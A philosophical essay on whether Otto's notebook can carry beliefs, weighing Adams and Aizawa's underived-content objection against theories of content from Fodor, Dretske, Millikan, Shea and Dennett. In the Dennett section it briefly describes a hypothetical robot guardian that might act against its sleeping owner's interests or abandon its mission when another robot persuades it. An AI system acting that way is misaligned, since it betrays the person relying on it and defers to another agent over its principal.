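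Their remaining argument is that people can't assign meanings to brain states by agreement, as they can to flags, because they can't pick those states out. They end by asking whether a mental image of Abraham Lincoln could really mean George Washington.

The argument is sound for groups of neurons, but the person imagining can pick out her image another way, by attending to the circle on the left, without knowing anything about her neurons. It seems she can let the circle stand for the Greeks, much as a general at dinner can let a salt cellar stand for a regiment. She could even let an image of Lincoln stand for Washington as an aid to memory. Adams and Aizawa could fairly reply that she uses thoughts with underived content to decide this, and that the image still depicts Lincoln whatever she decides.

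Clark's example shows that an item in a cognitive process can have derived content as well as underived content. Critics say Otto's notebook entry has only derived content, and the example includes no item like that. It therefore doesn't refute the view that every sign in a mind must have some underived content.

### The Martians' memory

Clark imagines critics answering that the circles trigger brain activity with underived content, and that the person's understanding consists in this activity. He replies that the same happens when Otto reads his notebook. But critics can then ask about the inscription before Otto reads it, since Inga's stored belief presumably has underived content all along. Clark finds this question harder and suspects that it raises a problem for the whole idea of underived content.

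To avoid the question, Clark imagines Martians whose biology lets them store bit-mapped images of printed words. A bit-map records a picture point by point, as a scanner does. When a Martian needs the text, signals from the store reach its visual cortex, and the Martian reads the words. Clark thinks we would not hesitate to count the store as part of the Martian's cognitive system, even before the Martian retrieves anything. Yet the store holds only images of ordinary conventional writing. He compares the Martians to human memory experts who recall a passage by picturing the original page and inspecting it.

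Clark used the Martians again in *Intrinsic content, active memory and the extended mind* (2005). In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, he complains that Adams and Aizawa discussed the circles, which he considers the weaker example, but not the Martians. He argues that if we accept the Martian store, only a prejudice in favour of skin and skull could stop us from accepting Otto's notebook.

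Adams and Aizawa responded to the Martian case elsewhere. According to a post by the philosopher Neil Levy on the Brains blog, they answer that the Martians are merely a thought experiment, while their own claim is a contingent one about human beings. Aizawa explained in the comments that they mean their theory to be falsifiable, so it should be possible to imagine an agent that doesn't fit it. Refuting the theory would require finding such an agent, not just imagining one: a cognitive agent whose cognitive processes don't involve underived content.

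Their book responds similarly to Clark's 2005 article. In a passage Aizawa quotes, they say that their view would be inconsistent unless underived content could occur outside the brain and body. Adams and Aizawa (2010) later set out to defend their general position against Clark and Menary in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition*. By cognitivism they mean, roughly, the view that thinking consists of handling underived representations in a fairly limited number of ways.

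The appeal to contingency is only partly convincing. Adams and Aizawa make a contingent claim about where human cognition happens, but they also offer underived content as a necessary condition for cognition, and an imagined counterexample can be a good objection to a necessary condition. If someone imagines lakes full of XYZ, chemists say that the liquid isn't water and keep the claim that water is H2O. Similarly, Adams and Aizawa could say that a Martian store without underived content isn't cognitive, however natural it would be to call it a memory. Their defense would then rely entirely on what scientists have found out about brains.

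They have a better answer, based on their distinction between marks and mental representations of marks. The Martian's image comes from seeing a page. It may represent the shapes of the letters without any convention, just as a memory of a leaf may represent the shape of the leaf. The image also has content about the museum, and that content is conventional. The ink in Otto's notebook doesn't represent the shapes of letters, because it consists of letters, just as the shapes on the Tetris screen are the blocks. So the Martian's store has some underived content, which Otto's page lacks. Someone who accepts the every-sign reading can therefore admit the store and exclude the notebook without mentioning the skull.

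But Clark's argument may still work if the store has some underived content. Suppose a Martian once read that the museum is on 53rd Street, accepted it, and has relied on a stored image of the text ever since. If the Martian believes this about the museum between readings, then the image carries the belief. The image's content about the museum would still be conventional, even though it represents the shapes of the letters without convention. The difficulty for Clark is that people may readily accept that the store is part of the Martian's memory but hesitate to say which beliefs, if any, the unread images amount to.

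Levy offers real examples. People with eidetic recall can picture a scene after it has gone and find things in the picture that they hadn't noticed before. Some can read a text from memory after only briefly scanning it, as Clark's Martians do. One woman memorised a pattern of random dots and mentally merged it with a second pattern in front of her, which let her see a three-dimensional image hidden in the pair. Levy knows songs by heart from school assemblies, but he would have to run through them to find out what they are about. He concludes that some representations in his head are mental even though they don't currently have underived content.

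Aizawa asked whether Levy meant that the mental images in these cases had only derived content. Levy replied that some internal representations have no underived content until the person does something with them, but he wasn't claiming that any cognitive process involves only derived content. We count these representations as mental, so a notebook entry's lack of underived content before someone uses it is no reason to treat the entry differently.

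Levy's songs don't quite establish this. His memory of a song may represent a sequence of words without relying on any convention, even if it doesn't represent what the words are about. The examples also suggest that storing words is different from believing them. If Levy has to sing a song through to learn that it is about a shipwreck, he didn't really remember that beforehand. The woman had no belief about the hidden image until she merged the patterns. These cases are good evidence that a mind can store material its owner has yet to interpret, but poor evidence that this material is already a belief in what the owner will learn by interpreting it.

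Unlike Levy, Otto understood the address and accepted it when he wrote it down, which makes it more plausible that he believes it now. But this reason depends on his past endorsement of the entry, not on the comparison with Martians.

### Storage and use

Clark thinks the objection also overlooks a difference between storing a record and using it. When Otto looks up the address, the notebook is part of a process that includes his perceptions and thoughts, which have underived content if anything does. When Otto isn't using the notebook, it is, on Clark's view, only part of the supervenience base of some of his standing beliefs, meaning the set of physical facts that together determine whether he has them.

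Clark then points out that the idea of a standing belief already refers to what would happen in use. Otto's entries are "poised", in Clark's word, to take part in processes that include underived content, and Clark thinks this is what matters for standing beliefs. He therefore proposes a weaker requirement. Critics can demand at most that stored items with derived content have some link to items that have underived content when in use, and Otto's notebook has such a link.

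Like Otto's notebook, a guidebook in a shop is ready to set off contentful thoughts in anyone who opens it and can read the language. The same is true of almost all writing, so if a link of this kind is enough, the requirement of underived content no longer excludes any legible text. Clark can accept this result, since he relies on the conditions about access and trust to separate the notebook from the guidebook. But then the requirement plays no part in separating them. Critics who think it matters how a belief gets its content will say that Clark has dropped their requirement, though he presents his proposal as a way of meeting it.

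Before Otto looks in his notebook, he wants to see the exhibition and perhaps expects the notebook to help him. On the critics' account, neither state has the content that the museum is on 53rd Street. He acquires an underived state with that content by reading the entry, and that state, which is in his head, can then guide his walk. So before he reads the entry, when Clark and Chalmers say that it already carries his belief, nothing in Otto has the content of that belief underived. Inga has a state with that underived content the whole time, if stored memories have underived content at all.

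The entry would produce underived content if Otto read it, but that doesn't remove this difference, because being ready to form a belief isn't always the same as having it. A man with a spider under his cup is ready to believe it is there, since he would see it if he lifted the cup, but he doesn't believe it yet. Clark and Chalmers can reply that Otto has accepted the address before and that it explains why he walks where he does, neither of which is true of the man and the spider. This is a good reply, but it relies on the role the entry plays in Otto's life, so the underived content that appears when he reads it adds nothing to the case.

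Clark's letter to the London Review of Books describes "memory glasses," which make the step of reading less obvious. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tried them out for people with impaired visual recognition. The glasses match what the wearer sees, such as a face, with stored information and then supply a cue, such as a name. They can flash the cue too briefly for the wearer to consciously notice it, and Clark reports that it still improves performance. As with Diva's device, he considers it unimportant that the cue passes through the senses.

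The glasses are good evidence against a rule that excludes whatever a person has to consult consciously. But a flashed name, like the numerals on Diva's screen, has derived content, and it helps only someone who knows whose name it is. The wearer still interprets the name, though now unconsciously.

### Parts and wholes

The most general part of Clark's reply is that even if a thing must have some property to be of a certain kind, it doesn't follow that every part of its supervenience base must have that property too. Perhaps a system must be capable of conscious awareness to be cognitive, but it would be crazy to demand that each of its parts be capable of awareness. Or perhaps a moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, but many parts of the agent can't do so, including some that this reasoning depends on.

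Clark concludes that even if a cognitive agent must have some states with underived content, it doesn't follow that every part of the agent must have them. He says Adams and Aizawa have given no reason to think otherwise.

The principle is correct, and Adams and Aizawa rely on something similar when they say that a sound system has parts that make no sound. The principle refutes any direct inference from "Otto's mind must have underived content" to "each part of Otto's mind must have it". But it doesn't show that the entry is a vehicle of his belief, for two reasons.

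The idea of a supervenience base is broad. If Putnam and Burge are right, a woman's belief about water depends partly on the liquid in the rivers where she grew up. Facts about those rivers then belong to the supervenience base of her belief, but nobody infers that the rivers are vehicles of it. So showing that Otto's belief depends partly on his notebook is not enough to establish Clark and Chalmers's thesis.

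A part may also need a property because of the job it does. A sound system can include a silent amplifier, but whatever serves as its speaker must produce sound. On Clark and Chalmers's account, Otto's entry fixes which street he believes the museum is on, and this is why his belief differs from Twin Otto's. So if the entry belongs to his belief at all, it is the part that carries the content.

Critics can therefore accept Clark's principle and make a narrower claim, that whatever carries the content of a belief must have that content underived. They need only this claim to argue that Otto's entry is not one of his beliefs, however many parts of his mind, if any, have derived content.

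Clark would ask for a reason to believe it, and the reasons considered so far fall short. The contrast between words and thoughts, the practice of psychologists and Fodor's point that records depend on thoughts are all compatible with a mind in which most beliefs have underived content and a few, such as Otto's, do not. The narrower claim is a reasonable hypothesis about beliefs, but Adams and Aizawa haven't established it. Clark hasn't refuted it either, because his principle about parts in general doesn't tell us what this particular part must be like. (He also mentions a more radical reply, that the entries might have gained underived content from their role in Otto's life. If so, they would satisfy even the narrower claim.)

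### An extended mind without outside vehicles

Some philosophers conclude that Clark and Chalmers proved less than they claimed, because something can belong to a mind without carrying a belief. O'Regan (2010), in *Re-Thinking the Extended Mind*, argues that they establish only that the machinery of the mind extends, meaning whatever enables a person to have mental states, including the mechanisms that form beliefs. Something can enable a mental state without being part of it. He asks in what sense the mental state itself could extend if underived content is what makes a state mental and all such content is in the head.

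O'Regan thinks that Clark weakened his position by accepting underived content as a requirement and offering only a special relationship between the notebook and contentful states inside Otto. He advises defenders of the extended mind to reject the requirement and look for a different mark of the mental. He considers enactivism, a family of theories that deny that the mind is based on mental representations, the most promising approach.

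O'Regan's question is fair, but it assumes that a state's content determines where the state is located. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, and the notebook is involved in what Otto's standing belief does. O'Regan allows that the functional aspects of some mental states may extend beyond the head in special cases, though he considers that result too modest to be of much interest. It would matter a good deal for Otto, since it would make the notebook part of what plays the role of belief. It still wouldn't show that the ink has the content a belief requires.

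Levy draws a different lesson from the same gap. He distinguishes the extended mind from vehicle externalism, the view that items outside the head can carry mental content. He suggests that the argument from underived content is best seen as an argument against vehicle externalism. Someone could fully accept that argument, hold that all mental content is in "mentalese", the brain's own inner language, and still believe in an interesting kind of extended mind.

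Levy's model comes from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that the mind contains many separate modules for different subjects. On this view, sentences of natural language combine the outputs of several modules. A person silently rehearses a sentence, which makes it available to the modules, and they translate it back into mentalese. The resulting thought has underived content, but the person could not have formed it without the sentence, whose content is derived. Levy proposes that diagrams, models or graphics on a computer might play the same role. The computer would then be a component of his thinking, though every content of his thoughts would be in mentalese.

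Aizawa replied that he and Adams could happily accept most of this. Pencil and paper let people do sums they could not do otherwise, and language may make some thoughts possible. In his view, this shows only that such tools are useful, and a powerful process need not be a cognitive one. Carruthers, who joined the discussion, also denied that his theory supports extended cognition. He said that the events between hand and eye, when graphite marks appear on paper and reflect light, are of no interest to cognitive science, even if the thinking could not continue without them.

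Levy thinks this undervalues the tools. In reply to the point that paper and brains work differently, he says that this difference is why extending one's mind is worthwhile. Another commenter, Mike Bruno, objects that the model isn't interactive enough to count as Clark and Chalmers's active externalism. Levy answers that, for Carruthers, rehearsing an inner sentence is sometimes an inseparable part of the episode that carries the thought. But Carruthers's claim is about inner speech, so Levy needs a further argument to show that a graph on a screen can be an equally inseparable part of a thought.

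Even if he can supply one, his model doesn't support Clark and Chalmers's conclusion about Otto. On this model, the notebook could be part of Otto's thinking while he uses it, and reading the entry could lead to a thought in mentalese that the museum is on 53rd Street. That thought would carry the content, but Clark and Chalmers said that Otto believed this before he opened the notebook, when the only record of the address was the written entry.

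## Could the notebook's entries acquire underived content?

In *Supersizing the mind*, Clark suggests that any symbol, inside or outside the head, may mean what it does because of "its behavior-supporting role (and maybe its causal history)" in some larger system. If Otto's entry does for him what a memory does for other people, it may have acquired underived content as well, even though it looks like English and he has to interpret it when he looks it up.

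The underived content would have to belong to the ink itself. Aizawa makes this explicit in a 2010 blog post, *Correction to*. He admits that it is too loose to say that cognitive processes involve representations with underived content, because Otto's use of the notebook presumably involves such representations in his brain. He instead requires that the vehicles of content in a cognitive process have underived content themselves. This amounts to the every-sign reading, on which every part of the process that has content must have underived content.

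When someone replied to the post by quoting Clark's suggestion, Aizawa answered that notebook entries could in principle get underived content from their role but typically don't. He thought Clark would agree, since he took Clark to be pointing out only a possibility. This probably overstates the agreement, because Clark writes that once we understand the entries' role well enough, we may find that they are in fact on a par with Otto's biological memory, which is a claim about the notebook Otto already has. But Clark doesn't develop the suggestion. On the next page he calls the idea that the entries are wholly conventional "quite compelling" and returns to arguing that a mind can have some parts with derived content.

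Clark disputes Adams and Aizawa's remark that whatever produces underived content seems to exist only in brains. He mentions silicon replacements for neurons, and also artificially evolved creatures, whose states may have content that doesn't come from convention. But he recognises that this doesn't help Otto's notebook entry, because the critics object that the entry depends on public conventions.

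### Fisher's challenge

Fisher had raised the same possibility in 2008, in a critical notice of Adams and Aizawa's book *The Bounds of Cognition*. He argued that the requirement of underived content is too strong, and that objects outside the head might meet it.

To show that it is too strong, he listed four kinds of mental state that seem to get their content from other mental states:

- Thoughts and experiences get theirs from perceptions.
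- Some perceptions get part of theirs from other perceptions.
- Long-term memories get theirs from perceptions and short-term memories.
- Imaginings get theirs from the perceptions associated with them.

Aizawa considered this the most compelling attack on the requirement in print. He met it by restricting "derived" to content that depends on convention.

Fisher also complained that Adams and Aizawa never considered whether a notebook like Otto's might satisfy the theories of content they mention. Aizawa replied that Fisher had missed a passage in which he and Adams say they don't presuppose that objects outside the head lack underived content. He wrote that we have to judge case by case whether a particular object has it.

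One of these theories, Robert Cummins's picture theory, holds that a thing represents whatever shares its structure. Fisher noted that this theory would give content to a great many things. Aizawa agreed, but counted this against the theory. He added that sharing a structure is symmetrical, while representing is not. A street plan may represent Manhattan, but Manhattan doesn't represent the plan. He also pointed out that he and Adams endorse none of the theories and have published criticisms of both Fodor's and Cummins's.

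Aizawa answers Fisher's two objections separately, but his answer to the first makes the second more pressing. Once "derived" means dependent on convention, we have to check whether the entry has any content that doesn't depend on convention. Aizawa's reply doesn't do this for Otto's case. To do so, we would have to ask, for each theory of content, whether the entry "The museum is on 53rd Street" meets the theory's condition for having content, and whether it does so only because Otto reads English.

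### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor explained content by causal laws. Let "X → S" mean that it is a law that Xs cause occurrences of the symbol S. On his theory, S means X if:

1. X → S holds.
2. Xs have actually caused some occurrences of S.
3. For anything else, Y, that causes occurrences of S, Y → S depends on X → S but not the other way round. If X → S failed, Y → S would fail too, but if Y → S failed, X → S would still hold.

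The third condition allows for error. Under it, a mental symbol can mean *dog* rather than *dog or fox at dusk*, even though foxes at dusk sometimes cause it.

The conditions apply to single symbols, so we can start with the word "museum" in Otto's notebook. Museums cause him to write it, for example when a friend tells him about one. Suppose he once mistakes a railway station with tall columns for a museum and writes "museum" next to its address. He wouldn't have written it there if he didn't write the word for museums, but he would still write it for museums if he never mistook a station for one. So the word meets all three conditions, and "53rd Street" meets them in much the same way.

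But the entry meets the theory's conditions only because Otto knows English. Museums cause him to write "museum" because he knows what the word means and wants to record something about a museum. If he had grown up speaking only French, they would cause him to write "musée". The theory explains how one symbol in the entry stands for the museum and another for the street, but English grammar is needed to combine them into the claim that the museum is on the street.

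Fodor meant his theory to apply to mental symbols, but critics can't exclude the entry on that ground without assuming that it isn't a mental symbol, which is the question at issue. They also can't require that no beliefs come between a symbol and the thing it represents. A physicist's mental symbol for protons is connected with protons through instruments and through theories she believes, and Fodor accepted connections of this kind. A better restriction is that the connection must not depend on anyone understanding the symbol to mean that thing. This excludes the entry, because Otto has to know what "museum" means, but keeps the physicist's symbol, because she can think about protons without knowing what her brain states mean. However, the restriction comes from the definition of derived content and isn't among Fodor's conditions, so critics have to add it to his theory.

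### Dretske's learned functions

On Dretske's account of belief, a state acquires the function of indicating something through learning. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking a key only while a light is red. A state of its brain, C, occurs when the light is red, so the food strengthens the connection between C and pecking. C now causes the bird to peck because C indicated a red light during training. On Dretske's theory, this gives C the function of indicating a red light, and C therefore represents that the light is red, even if something else later triggers it.

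The learning requirement avoids a familiar problem for Dretske's earlier theory, which explained content in terms of carrying information. Salay (2021) raises the problem in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*. A thermostat's metal strip carries information about the temperature and uses it to switch the heating on and off, so the earlier theory seems to give content to an obviously mindless device. The strip fails the later test because it didn't get its job through anything the thermostat learned.

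Otto's entry may also fail this test. He has learned to rely on the notebook as a whole because it has served him well, but he may never have used the entry about the museum. In that case, no past success has given that entry the function of sending him to 53rd Street. Yet Clark and Chalmers say he has the belief before he first looks up the entry.

If Otto visits the museum every week, his notebook entry has a history of success. But he walked to 53rd Street the first time because he understood the sentence, so no training was needed to connect the entry with the walk. On Dretske's own account, people can give a function to something that learning has not shaped. A petrol gauge indicates how much petrol is in the tank, but this is its job because its makers and users gave it that job. Otto likewise gave the entry the job of recording the address.

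A red sticker by Otto's front door would have a better chance of acquiring underived content than the notebook's entries. If he had learned to turn left when he saw it because doing so had often taken him where he wanted to go, training would explain the sticker's effect on him. Even then, a critic could say that the training changed his brain, and that the learned function belongs to the brain state the sticker triggers rather than to the sticker.

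### Millikan's consumers

On Millikan's theory, the content of a sign depends on the system that uses it, which she calls its consumer. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other bees watch and fly out. The angle and length of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. When earlier generations of bees found food by following a dance, they succeeded because the food was where this rule placed it. So the dance means there is nectar at that place. The rule gives a dance content even if no bee has danced at that angle before. An entry can therefore have content on the day Otto writes it, which is harder to explain on Dretske's theory.

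The entry does well on this test. Otto is the consumer, and the entry helps him in the normal way only if the museum is on 53rd Street, so its content is that the museum is there. The notebook's consumer is easier to identify than that of many brain states. According to Salay, the philosopher Nicholas Shea rejects theories like Millikan's partly because it is hard to say which parts of the brain consume signals from which others, so on these theories neurons might have no content.

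Millikan applied her theory to public language as well as to thoughts and bee dances. On this theory, an English sentence has content because it has a history of helping speakers and hearers under certain conditions. The rule that connects Otto's entry with the museum's location is a rule of English, so the entry would meet the theory's test for underived content even if he never used it. The same sentence in a guidebook that nobody has bought has the same content for the same reason. Clark, however, needs Otto's use of the entry to add something.

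Millikan's account challenges the critics' use of the word "convention". She thinks of a convention as roughly a pattern that people copy because others have followed it, whether or not anyone intended it to mean anything. If she is right, a sentence can be conventional without taking its content from anyone's thoughts. Critics could reply that they count conventional content as derived however conventions work. That would still stop the notebook entry from counting as a belief, but it gives up Fodor's explanation of why it matters whether content is derived, which was that written signs depend on thoughts for their meaning.

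It is easier to see what the entry lacks by considering an alien from Fisher's review, who remembers things by writing with a tiny pencil inside his head. Fisher counts this as memory. Aizawa, who calls the alien Marty, says he can either accept Marty as a counterexample or deny that Marty is a cognitive agent, and he prefers to deny it. He says that someone could perhaps get to the Museum of Modern Art without really thinking about it. His reason for the denial is based on how human memory works. For instance, people remember the first and last items on a list best, and Marty's pencil marks would presumably show no such pattern.

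Aizawa doesn't say that Marty's marks have only derived content, and they may not. If Marty's species evolved to make and follow these marks by instinct, as bees make and follow dances, the marks would have content on Millikan's theory without any public language. They would still have it if the pencil wrote on a pad outside his head. So on this theory, a record outside the head could have underived content. The entries in Otto's notebook don't, if conventional content counts as derived, because he writes in English.

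### Functional role

On functional role theories, a symbol's content depends on what tends to produce it, what follows from it in reasoning and what behaviour it leads to. Inga's memory means that the museum is on 53rd Street because hearing the address produced it, and because it leads her to 53rd Street when she wants to see an exhibition. If she learns that 53rd Street is closed to cars, the memory and this new information together lead her to leave the car at home.

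Aizawa saw this kind of theory in Clark's suggestion, and it is the most favourable to Otto. Hearing the address led him to write the entry, and the entry leads him to the museum. If he reads that 53rd Street is closed to cars, he too can work out what to do. The entry meets the theory's condition because Otto reads English, but someone who holds the theory may not object to that. Inga's memory also has its role only because other parts of her brain respond to it in the right way. In the larger system that includes the notebook, Otto's knowledge of English could do the same for the entry.

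It is hard to decide whether the notebook entry or Otto's brain state has the role of a belief. Critics can say that the brain state he acquires by reading the entry has that role, and that the entry merely causes that state.

Clark reports an example from the philosopher Terry Dartnall that supports the critics here. Suppose a chip in someone's head gives him access to a treatise on nuclear physics, perhaps in a language he doesn't understand. He doesn't thereby know any nuclear physics. Dartnall concluded that "sterile text" cannot support cognition. Clark rejects this conclusion, and it does go too far, since Otto understands his notebook and the man with the chip may understand nothing of the treatise. But the example does show that a text has the role of a belief only for someone who understands it. Inga doesn't need to understand the physical trace of her memory, or even know that she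 has one.

A functional role theorist can still insist that a symbol's content depends only on its role, not on how it came to have that role. On that view, Clark's suggestion succeeds if the entry's role is close enough to that of a memory. Critics would then have to show that the roles differ, or give up the theory.

### Shea's task functions and Salay's reply

Shea proposed a more recent theory, varitel semantics, in 2018. As Salay describes it, he wanted a theory that gives content to neurons but not to thermostats. On his view, a component of a system has content if it corresponds to something in the world and this correspondence helps explain how the system reaches a goal. The system must keep pursuing the goal despite obstacles. A rat in a maze, for example, can take different routes to the place where it expects food, depending on what is in its way. Patterns in its brain that correspond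 to places in the maze help explain why it keeps getting there. A thermostat lacks this persistence because it stops working when a part breaks.

Otto passes the part of the test that concerns goals. If the police have closed a road, he takes another route. The entry corresponds to the museum's location, and this helps explain why he arrives. But the theory gives content only to mechanisms inside a system. If the system is Otto's body, the notebook is outside it and doesn't qualify, but if the system is Otto together with his notebook, the entry is one of its inner parts. Clark and Chalmers include the notebook in the system and their critics don't, so the theory can't settle their dispute without an independent way of determining where the system ends.

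Salay rejects Shea's whole approach, along with the theories of Fodor, Dretske and Millikan that it was meant to improve on. She says they all try to explain thought by finding physical items in the head that carry content. She objects that Shea compares explanations in terms of content only with accounts that trace one small cause after another, and not with rival theories such as dynamical systems theory, which describes how a whole system changes over time without assigning content to its parts. This is a fair objection to any claim that we must posit inner content, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

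She also suspects that "content" has two meanings here. A mental representation can't lose its content and still exist, because being about something makes it the representation it is, but a pattern of neurons could lose its connection with what it represents and go on working. The distinction between a state and its vehicle explains this without a second meaning. Inga's belief that the museum is on 53rd Street couldn't have been a belief about penguins, though the neurons that carry it could have carried something else, as could the ink in a notebook.

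Salay accepts that people use representations, for example when they compare two routes and plan to take the shorter one, but she denies that we should explain this by representations inside the head. Her externalist account instead gives an important role to the physical and social surroundings in which a person develops, and she sees it as building on the work of Clark and other defenders of extended minds. If she is right, critics can no longer say that Inga's memory is a representation with underived content and Otto's entry isn't. But this would make the two cases alike only by denying that Inga has inner content. It wouldn't give Otto's ink underived content, especially if people learn to use written words from the society around them.

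### When English and use disagree

In Clark and Chalmers's story, the conventions of English and Otto's use of the entry give it the same content, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. The following invented example separates them.

Otto lives on 80th Street in Manhattan, so the museum is south (downtown) of his home. He always writes "uptown" when he means downtown, so his notebook contains the sentence "The museum is uptown from home." When he wants to see an exhibition, he reads the sentence, walks south and arrives. He has done the same for years with shops and friends' apartments, and he has never gone the wrong way.

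In English, the entry means that the museum is north of Otto's home, but judged by how he uses it, it means that the museum is to the south, which is true. If the entry is one of his beliefs, it must be the belief that the museum is to the south. Clark and Chalmers credit him with a belief to explain why he walks south, and he wouldn't walk south if he wanted to reach the museum and believed it was to the north.

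Most of the theories can allow "uptown" to mean south in Otto's notebook. On Fodor's theory, it means south because places to the south cause Otto to write it, and a place to the north does so only when he takes it to be south. On a functional role theory, it means south because of where it leads him. On Millikan's theory, the answer depends on whether we look at the word's history among English speakers or in Otto's notebook. So the rules of English are not the only possible source of an entry's content. This helps Clark, because critics can't show that an entry's content is borrowed just by pointing out that the entry is an English sentence.

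But Otto means downtown by "uptown". He wrote the word to record that the museum was to the south, and he understands it that way when he reads it. He is in effect using a private code with one unusual word. Fodor's explanation in the London Review of Books covers this case, since he held that Otto's inscriptions mean what Otto meant to record. So far, the content fixed by use still comes from Otto's intentions, so it is derived.

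In a variant of the example, Otto never has that intention. Whenever someone tells him that a place is to the south, he misunderstands and thinks it is to the north. He then writes "uptown", meaning what other English speakers mean by it. Later, when he has forgotten the conversation, he misreads the word as "downtown" and walks south. The two mistakes cancel out, and since he always arrives, he never discovers either. Both English and his intention when he wrote the entry give it the content that the museum is to the north, and only his later use gives it the content that the museum is to the south. So content fixed by use can differ from what the writer intended. But critics can still say that this content comes from his interpretation when he reads the entry, because he takes the word to mean south.

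Suppose Otto can no longer read, which removes the interpretation. The look of the page still makes him turn south at his front door, because turning south has so often brought him to the museum. Convention, intention and interpretation no longer explain what the page makes him do. The page works like the red sticker, and if it has any content, that content is plausibly underived. But the page now does very little of what a belief does. Otto can't use it to tell a friend where the museum is, or to work out that a café next door to the museum is also south of his home.

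This content depends on how Otto uses the page, but that alone does not make it derived. If all use by a mind made content derived, Inga's memories would have derived content too, since her mind uses them. So use must make content derived only when a person uses something as a sign and understands it. That leaves Clark with a difficulty about notebooks in particular. While Otto understands his entry, it can guide his reasoning as a belief would, but his understanding explains why it has the content it has. Once he no longer understands it, its content may be underived, but it guides only his movements and not his reasoning.

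Clark's suggestion requires an outside record that takes part in reasoning without its owner having to understand it as a sign. None of these theories rules out such a record. Diva's wired circuit, whose signals help her divide without anyone reading them, comes closer to being one than Otto's notebook does.

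## Is any content underived?

The case against Otto's notebook assumes that his entry has derived content and Inga's memory doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies this difference. In *Kinds of Minds*, he compares a shopping list on paper with the same list held in memory, and claims that the remembered list has derived content too, "for the same reasons".

Dennett accepts the usual account of the paper list, on which pencil marks mean nothing by themselves. A reader of the sentence "Our mothers bore us" has to ask the writer whether it is about boredom or birth. But Dennett explains the meaning of something inside the head, such as a mental image, by its place in the brain's activities and its part in guiding the body. An item can play such a part without anyone intending it to mean anything. A shopper can decide that "E" on her paper will stand for eggs, but she doesn't decide what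 her memory of the list stands for. Clark suggested that such a role might give an item underived content. Dennett therefore needs a further reason to call the remembered list's content derived, and he finds it in the origin of the brain.

### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett made his fullest case in an essay of the 1980s, which begins with a vending machine built to accept US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an inner state that Dennett calls Q. Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and we would say that the machine has then made a mistake. But slugs and quarters cause Q by the same physical laws, so nothing in the mechanism makes quarters the right cause and slugs the wrong one. Q means that there is a quarter in the slot, rather than a quarter or a slug, only because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

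Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama without changing its mechanism. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. Dennett holds that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the state that used to mean a US quarter means a quarter-balboa from the first coin onwards, and a US quarter counts as a slug. If the machine arrived by accident, the state means nothing until someone in Panama puts the machine to use.

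Few philosophers would object so far, since a vending machine is a standard example of derived content. But Dennett applies the same rules to people. He imagines a planet whose inhabitants use the word "horses" for animals that only trained biologists could distinguish from horses. A man from Earth arrives and sees one. Dennett asks whether the man believes, falsely, that he is looking at a horse or, truly, that he is looking at one of the local animals. Putnam's view of water on Twin Earth suggests that his belief is about the kind of animal he grew up with. Dennett thinks there may be no right answer, just as there may be none about the machine during its first days in Panama.

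### The robot and the sleeper

A vending machine may seem too simple to compare with people, so Dennett next describes a much more capable artefact. A woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century plans to sleep in a hibernation capsule until 2401. She can't rely on her descendants to look after her, so she builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. It may also have to compete or form alliances with any robots other people have built for the same purpose.

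She can't guide the robot while she is asleep, so it must be able to learn from its errors and make its own plans, some of which may take a century. It can also report what it takes its own inner states to mean. It may act against her interests, for instance if another robot persuades it to give up its mission.

Anyone who thinks that artefacts can have only derived content must say that the robot's plans get their meaning from the woman who built it. Dennett argues that we are in the same position, drawing on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. On Dennett's view, natural selection shaped us to preserve our genes, much as the woman built the robot to preserve her. We can ignore that purpose and adopt others, but so can the robot. So if the robot's content derives from its builder, ours derives from natural selection.

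We can avoid this conclusion by allowing that the robot could have underived content. Dretske took this view in correspondence with Dennett, holding that an artefact could acquire underived content by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. Dennett replied that if trial and error during one life can give a state such content, trial and error over the history of a species should be able to do the same for innate states. This is a good objection to Dretske's insistence on individual learning, but it doesn't show that learned states lack underived content. If learning does produce such content, Dennett's reply implies that evolution does too.

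### What would follow for Otto

Dennett's cases might support any of three conclusions, which would affect the objection to Otto's notebook in different ways:

- **Nothing has underived content.** Inga does have beliefs, so underived content can't be necessary for belief, and the objection fails.
- **Derived content can be as real as any other.** Inga's memory may still have underived content, but critics need a reason for demanding it of every belief.
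- **There is no deeper fact about meaning.** When two interpretations of a state fit its use equally well, nothing further makes one of them correct. If all content depends on interpretation in this way, Inga's memory depends on it as much as Otto's entry does.

The robot example gives the strongest support to the claim that derived content can be real. Dennett gives a similar example in *Kinds of Minds*, where a robot pushes a cart through a supermarket with a note that looks like gibberish. When asked, the robot explains that the note reminds it to buy a half gallon of milk only if this costs less than two quarts, because quarts are easier to carry. Its engineers may have installed this rule, or the robot may have worked it out from experience. The note gets its meaning from the robot, whose own states may have derived content, so Dennett concludes that derived content can come from derived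 content. He asks what underived content would add, since the robot can already shop, plan and explain itself.

Dennett's robot example doesn't show that all content is derived. The robot's content comes partly from its engineers, and theirs must come from somewhere too. Dennett sees that this series has to end, and he ends it with natural selection, which he says has original intentionality if anything does. He therefore doesn't claim that all content is derived.

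### Four claims

Adams and Aizawa answered a later version of the argument, Dennett's "The Myth of Original Intentionality", in *Defending Non-Derived Content*. They distinguish four claims that he appears to want to establish:

1. Human beings have no original intentionality.
2. All the intentionality that human beings have is derived.
3. Original and derived intentionality don't really differ.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

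In "The Myth of Original Intentionality", Daniel Dennett appears to make four claims: (1) humans lack original, or underived, intentionality; (2) humans have only derived intentionality; (3) there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality; and (4) there is no original intentionality. In "Defending Non-Derived Content", Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims also conflict, since the second uses the distinction that the third rejects. And if human intentionality derives from an original intentionality that belongs to natural selection, the first two claims may be true but the fourth is false.

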